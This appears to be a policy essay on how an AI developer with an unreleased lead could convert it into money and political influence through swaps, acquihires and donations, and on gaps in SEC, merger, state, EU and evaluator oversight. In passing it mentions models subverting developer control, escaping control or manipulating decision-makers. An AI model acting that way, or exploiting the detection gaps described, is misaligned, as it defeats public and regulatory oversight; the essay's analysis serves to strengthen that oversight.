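An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached about 27 hours.

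If that pace continued, a developer whose system could initially do 27-hour tasks would have one that could do 63-hour tasks 134 days later, when its shareholdings appeared in a 13F. Task length would reach about 100 hours by the time the super PAC named its donor, and more than 600 hours by the time the nonprofit filed its tax return. A developer with a large lead would presumably start above 27 hours and might improve faster.

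The estimated pace of growth in time horizons holds up fairly well on METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

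But equal multiples of task length aren't always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models long ago passed the easy stretch, between about 2 and 30 minutes, so this is little reason to expect a slowdown now.

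Progress on real work may be slower than forecasts based on METR's measure imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared those forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

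Acquiring power often takes judgment, which METR's software tasks measure poorly. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing which company to buy or how to win over a senator is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the main creators of its time horizon measure that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI can take over. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

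A doubling in AI capability is also very different from a doubling in power. A developer's money would have to grow about tenfold a year to keep up with the time horizon. Even Situational Awareness took well over a year to grow that much, and then lost most of the money. At an extraordinary return of 50% a year, $1 billion would still become only about $1.16 billion in 134 days. A better system also wouldn't remove the 30-day wait before a merger.

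But a developer's power can also grow faster than its AI improves. A short position in legal-data shares before Anthropic's January 2026 release would have paid off within two trading days. A developer could have spent the money months before any quarterly report was due, even if its AI had not improved in the meantime.

### Staff and filings in 2026

The agencies that would have to read these reports lost many employees in 2025. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) reports that 871 employees, about 18% of the staff, left the SEC in the year to September 2025. By January 2026 the agency had about 4,000 employees, fewer than its average in any year since 2014.

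The Division of Trading and Markets, which oversees exchanges and swap dealers, lost 22% of its staff. The enforcement division lost 18%, and the number of economists and data analysts fell by 12%. GAO interviewed 61 employees, and 33 said departing staff had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. GAO didn't choose the 61 to represent the whole agency, and it interviewed them in May and June 2025, when some expected that the worst effects were still to come.

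An SEC spokesperson said that the agency has enough staff and resources (ShareCafe). It can still bring surveillance cases, as it did against Balli in November, but that case involved a familiar pattern of trades just before mergers. Connecting a swap position with a licence agreement and a political gift would be new work, and a smaller staff has less time for it. The enforcement division has also had unstable leadership, with its director leaving in March after less than seven months (Bloomberg Tax, *SEC Shakeup Renews Dispute Over Wall Street, Crypto Enforcement*, 2026).

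Merger filings rose while planned staffing at the agencies that review them fell. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*, gives a preliminary count of 2,555 deals for the year to September 2026, up from a preliminary 2,101 the year before. The FTC planned to cut its competition staff from 600 positions to 549 over the same period (*Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*). If it did, filings per position rose by about a third, although the FTC shares the reviews with the Justice Department. The White House also proposed cutting that department's Antitrust Division from 802 employees to 733 (Steidler, in *The President's Budget and Antitrust Programs*).

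The FTC has since asked for more money. Its chairman told MLex in June that it needed to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. Experience may be harder to rebuild than staff numbers. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the Antitrust Division's former chief said applicants no longer needed the substantial record the division used to require. In August a deputy in one of the FTC's merger divisions left for a law firm after nearly 20 years at the agency (Law360's *Paul Hastings Hires Longtime FTC Mergers Atty In DC*).

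The agencies still enforce merger law. Robinson reports that the FTC sued to block two multibillion-dollar deals in November and early December, and that the investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty over alleged violations of the filing rules. These cases concern ordinary competition and incomplete paperwork, which officials know how to investigate.

AI could make up for some of the lost staff. In August 2025 the SEC set up a task force to expand its use of AI, and its agreement with the CFTC calls for shared analytical tools and models. Neither agency has published evidence that AI has helped it connect records from different regimes.

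Officials could use ordinary commercial models to match company names across thousands of filings. Their difficulty would be getting lawful access to the confidential records and having a reason to look. Judging whether a strange series of deals made sense would be harder than matching names, and the developer would have a better system for it than the officials would.

### When outsiders get there first

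Journalists, rivals and investors can combine separate reports without being assigned to by an agency, and they can profit from finding something first. In 2012 they exposed a huge derivatives position at JPMorgan Chase before the bank's regulators understood it.

A JPMorgan office in London had been selling insurance against the default of large American companies, using contracts tied to an index. It sold so much that the index became unusually cheap compared with similar contracts on the individual companies. Hedge-fund traders noticed the price gap. Public data also showed that the market in these contracts was growing quickly. Some of the funds bet against the unknown seller, whom traders nicknamed the London Whale.

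Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal identified the trader and the bank in early April. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed the reports as a "tempest in a teapot", but on May 10 the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion. The final loss was at least $6.2 billion. The Senate subcommittee that later investigated Renaissance found that the bank's main regulator began a serious inquiry only after the press reports, even though it had staff working inside the bank.

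The first developer's swaps might leave similar traces. If the swaps were large enough, the banks' own trades would move share prices, and other traders would wonder who was behind them. But the Whale stood out because its position was enormous compared with its market. A developer that slowly built the same bet across 25 large software firms might not move any price enough to attract attention. In the Whale's case, the hedge funds also had little reason to warn the public until they had placed their own bets.

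Outsiders would learn about the licence and the hiring much sooner. The rival's remaining employees and its customers would know almost at once, and other AI developers would hear because they recruit from the same small group of engineers. Reporters covered Nvidia's deal with Groq immediately, without any merger filing. Reporters would have more trouble connecting the licence and the hiring to the swaps, the advisers and the nonprofit, because no public record would link those to the developer. The second developer's shareholding, lobbying registration and political gift would all be in its own name, so a reporter could find them in an afternoon.

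Outsiders also look for signs of the unreleased models themselves. In November 2026, dprkay redrew a chart from METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Two unreleased models on the chart had the same dates as public ones. dprkay guessed that the unreleased and public models were different versions of the same underlying models, separated by about three weeks' worth of AI progress. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm this, and the guess was possible only because Anthropic had let METR publish the chart.

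## Amending general rules, or requiring reports about AI itself

A developer that had never given METR access could have withheld even that chart. Reformers disagree about how to make detection depend less on a developer's goodwill. Some would extend general disclosure rules, which already have filers, auditors and penalties. Others want developers to report on their internal AI systems, because a record of a swap or a licence never shows the AI capability behind the transaction.

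### An AI section in the annual report

Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe in their annual reports how they manage such risks. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar requirements for AI. The SEC would first issue guidance on which AI activities and risks are material. It would then add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K and a permanent AI section to the annual report. That section would cover how the company uses AI in its products and operations, who oversees it, and which outside models, data and cloud suppliers the company depends on.

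The annual section would do more to reveal an unreleased lead than the incident item. The incidents Strauss and colleagues give as examples are all failures, such as a model that misprices loans, an outage, or the sudden loss of a supplier's model. A company whose system quietly makes money would have no incident to report. Hiding an internal model would also carry less risk of exposure than hiding a breach under the cyber rule. Attackers, customers and security firms often know about a breach, but nobody outside a developer needs to know about an internal model.

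To see what companies report now, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025. They used a small language model to classify the filings that had enough text, and it rated two-thirds of them positive. Most filings concerned business deals and financial results, and few mentioned risks. The biggest technology companies filed very few, with 14 from Amazon and 9 from Google. Companies evidently volunteer good news about AI when it might help their share price.

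None of this would apply to a private developer, so the plan also narrows the exemptions that let large firms stay private. The SEC would count every investor behind a fund. A company might have to register once it had raised $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders, and OpenAI would easily exceed either limit.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks new AI rules are unnecessary. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee considered recommending that companies define what they mean by AI and report how they deploy it and how their boards oversee it. Atkins rejected the idea because companies must already report such facts if they are material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025)). He said investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" (Nelson Mullins, *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related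 Disclosure Guidance*). By July 2026 he was considering a "materiality overlay" on the SEC's main disclosure regulation, which would presumably let a company skip a required item that didn't matter to its own investors (Atkins, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026)).

Atkins and his critics agree that materiality should be the test, but disagree about whether companies need detailed instructions for applying it. But the amount of money that counts as material grows with the size of the company, while the amount needed to gain political influence doesn't. A trading gain too small to matter to a large developer's investors could exceed everything the AI industry is known to have given to political groups before the 2026 midterms.

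### Publishing swaps and notifying acquihires

Two narrower changes would cover transactions that now escape the rules. One is the SEC's abandoned 2021 proposal to make investors publish large share-swap positions, which would have applied from $300 million or 5% of a company's shares. It would have required a developer with swaps on $1.5 billion of a chip supplier's shares to identify itself, but not one that spread $200 million across 25 software firms. The SEC doesn't appear to have replaced the proposal.

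By early December 2026, the merger agencies had not proposed a rule on acquihires. They could require a filing for any licence worth more than $133.9 million if the buyer also hired a quarter of the other firm's staff within a year. Nvidia's deal with Groq would have qualified, and officials could have examined it before the engineers left. A developer that took only the licence would still not have to file.

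Either change could also face the kind of court challenge over costs and benefits that brought down the longer merger form.

### Laws on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines laws and bills written for AI developers and finds three gaps. The first is scope. Many duties begin when a company releases a model, and it is often unclear when internal research becomes use that the law covers. The second is timing. A company can retrain an internal system every day and connect it to new tools, so an assessment from January may be out of date by March, even if no single change was large enough to trigger a new assessment. The third is information, because an internal model lacks the users, reviewers and competitors who talk about a released one.

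The third gap makes a regulator's job circular. Officials usually have to know that the law covers a company and its system before they can demand documents. But coverage may depend on the facts they want to demand, such as how much computing power the developer used in training and what the system now does. Kwon and Casper give the example of a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). But the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years with an internal system, and officials would have no reason to send a request.

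The problem is worse for identifying systems than for identifying developers. Officials already know that Anthropic and OpenAI build advanced models, but not how many internal models each company has or what it does with them.

Three sets of rules in California, New York and the EU already cover some internal use.

| Rules | Reports on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Whistleblower protection |
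|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | For employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 1, 2027 | Similar summaries, plus registration as a developer every two years | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None in the Act |
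| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of how the developer manages risk; detailed reports on a model only when it goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the EU's general whistleblower law, since August 2026 |

Both state laws require large developers to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Officials receive summaries without the test results behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking whether a summary is accurate. New York's register partly solves the circularity because developers must identify themselves, but it doesn't list their internal systems.

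A bigger limitation is how the laws define risk. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control. Betting against software firms and lobbying senators don't meet this definition, so a developer could file an honest summary every quarter without ever mentioning that its best model was choosing its trades.

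The EU's code comes closer because it requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including manipulation of important decision-makers. It might cover a system that deceived legislators. As Kwon and Casper read the Act, a developer that uses a model internally in the EU is probably covered, even if it sells nothing. A developer that uses the model only in a San Francisco office might not be covered.

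Whistleblower protection has a similar limit. Kwon and Casper argue that insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California's law protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. In large cases, the SEC can pay people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. But an engineer who reveals that her employer is making billions from trades that are legal in the United States has reported neither a catastrophe nor a violation. She may also have broken her confidentiality agreement.

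### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR access similar to an employee's (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six of them received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)).

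METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what evaluators can add to ordinary filings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Scripps News reported the findings to a general audience the day METR published them, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Although Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence, the public learned more about its internal models than it could have learned from any merger filing or lobbying report.

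OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", where employees talk to one another. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

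| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will study | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, including during internal use | Two reports; statements by employees only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts independently |
| Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Results on released models only |
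| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Of the restrictions, the one on Transluce is the biggest problem for detecting an unreleased lead. Its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they can't publish results about such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to the public or a regulator. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said, and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

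None of the four published scopes mentions trading, acquisitions or politics. The project in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, concerns models that disobey, so a model that follows its owner's instruction to pick takeover targets would pass. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader role, in which evaluators follow decisions about how the company deploys its models, talk to employees and identify blind spots. Someone in that role could come across a trading project, but would still have to regard it as part of the job. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, and such examiners were working inside JPMorgan while the London Whale's position grew.

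All these arrangements also depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called for mandatory independent audits, with more examination of models before companies use them internally.

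### What Congress has proposed

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. It also describes three bills that would go further, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

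The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing an unreleased lead, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a developer that never released its best model would not need approval. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

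None of these bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft by two House members would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse.

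### The remedies on the 2027 calendar

In the earlier example, a private developer gains a large lead on January 1, 2027 and uses swaps, a licence combined with hiring, political advisers and a nonprofit. Under present rules, no public record would contain its name that year. The table shows what each remedy would add if it were already in force.

| Remedy | First new record | Where detection could still fail |
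|---|---|---|
| AI section in annual reports | None, while the developer is private | Nobody records the activity |
| The same section, with large private firms included | An annual report by March 2028 | Too late, and trading may be immaterial |
| Publication of large swap positions | The developer's name, on the next business day | Readers see a bet but not the reason for it |
| Notification of acquihires | A confidential filing before the deal closes | Officials look only at competition |
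| State summaries of internal use | A confidential summary, around April 2027 | The summary covers catastrophes, not trading or politics |
| Evaluators with METR's access | A public report on capability, perhaps by spring 2027 | Nobody connects it with the transactions |

Publishing swaps would be the fastest remedy, and evaluators would reveal the most about the AI. The two would work better together, because someone who read in January that a developer had bet heavily against a software firm, and in the spring that the developer's internal research had doubled in pace, would have good reason to ask whether they were connected. But none of these remedies would reveal the political advisers, who contact no officials, or the nonprofit's donor.

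Evaluators could close part of this gap if the law also had them examine whether the company uses unreleased models to trade, choose acquisitions or influence politics. An employee with ordinary access could often find this out. The answer need not include technical details, so the developer would have a weaker case for redacting it. None of the proposals described here includes this question.

### What wider reporting would cost

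Adding a section to every annual report would burden thousands of listed companies to learn about a handful of developers. Rules aimed at developers are better targeted. California's strictest duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using computation above a very high threshold. But inspecting even a few companies takes scarce expertise. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI.

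Developers also have real secrets to protect. A detailed report on how an internal model works could help rivals catch up, and would show foreign spies which systems to steal. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug makers already handle similar confidential information. Publishing swap positions would likewise expose investors' plans.

False alarms would be common if a report depended on a single number. If developers had to alert officials whenever AI research reached twice its earlier pace, two honest developers with the same progress could reach opposite conclusions about whether to report. Lorica reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Companies could more consistently answer a question about what they use their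 models for, but many firms with no lead would also have to answer yes.

Officials might also misuse what they learn. Atkins has complained that politicians, interest groups and at times the SEC itself "weaponized" disclosure for social and political ends (PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech*). Access to a developer's internal systems would give an administration much more to misuse than an annual report does. AI executives and employees paid for rival campaigns in 2026, and Anthropic was in a dispute over the military's use of its models. A government evaluator could pass a company's lobbying plans to its opponents, or help an official time an investigation to hurt the company. Congress could limit this risk by forbidding evaluators to share their findings except for a few listed purposes. But a stricter limit would make it harder to compare those findings with trading records and merger filings.
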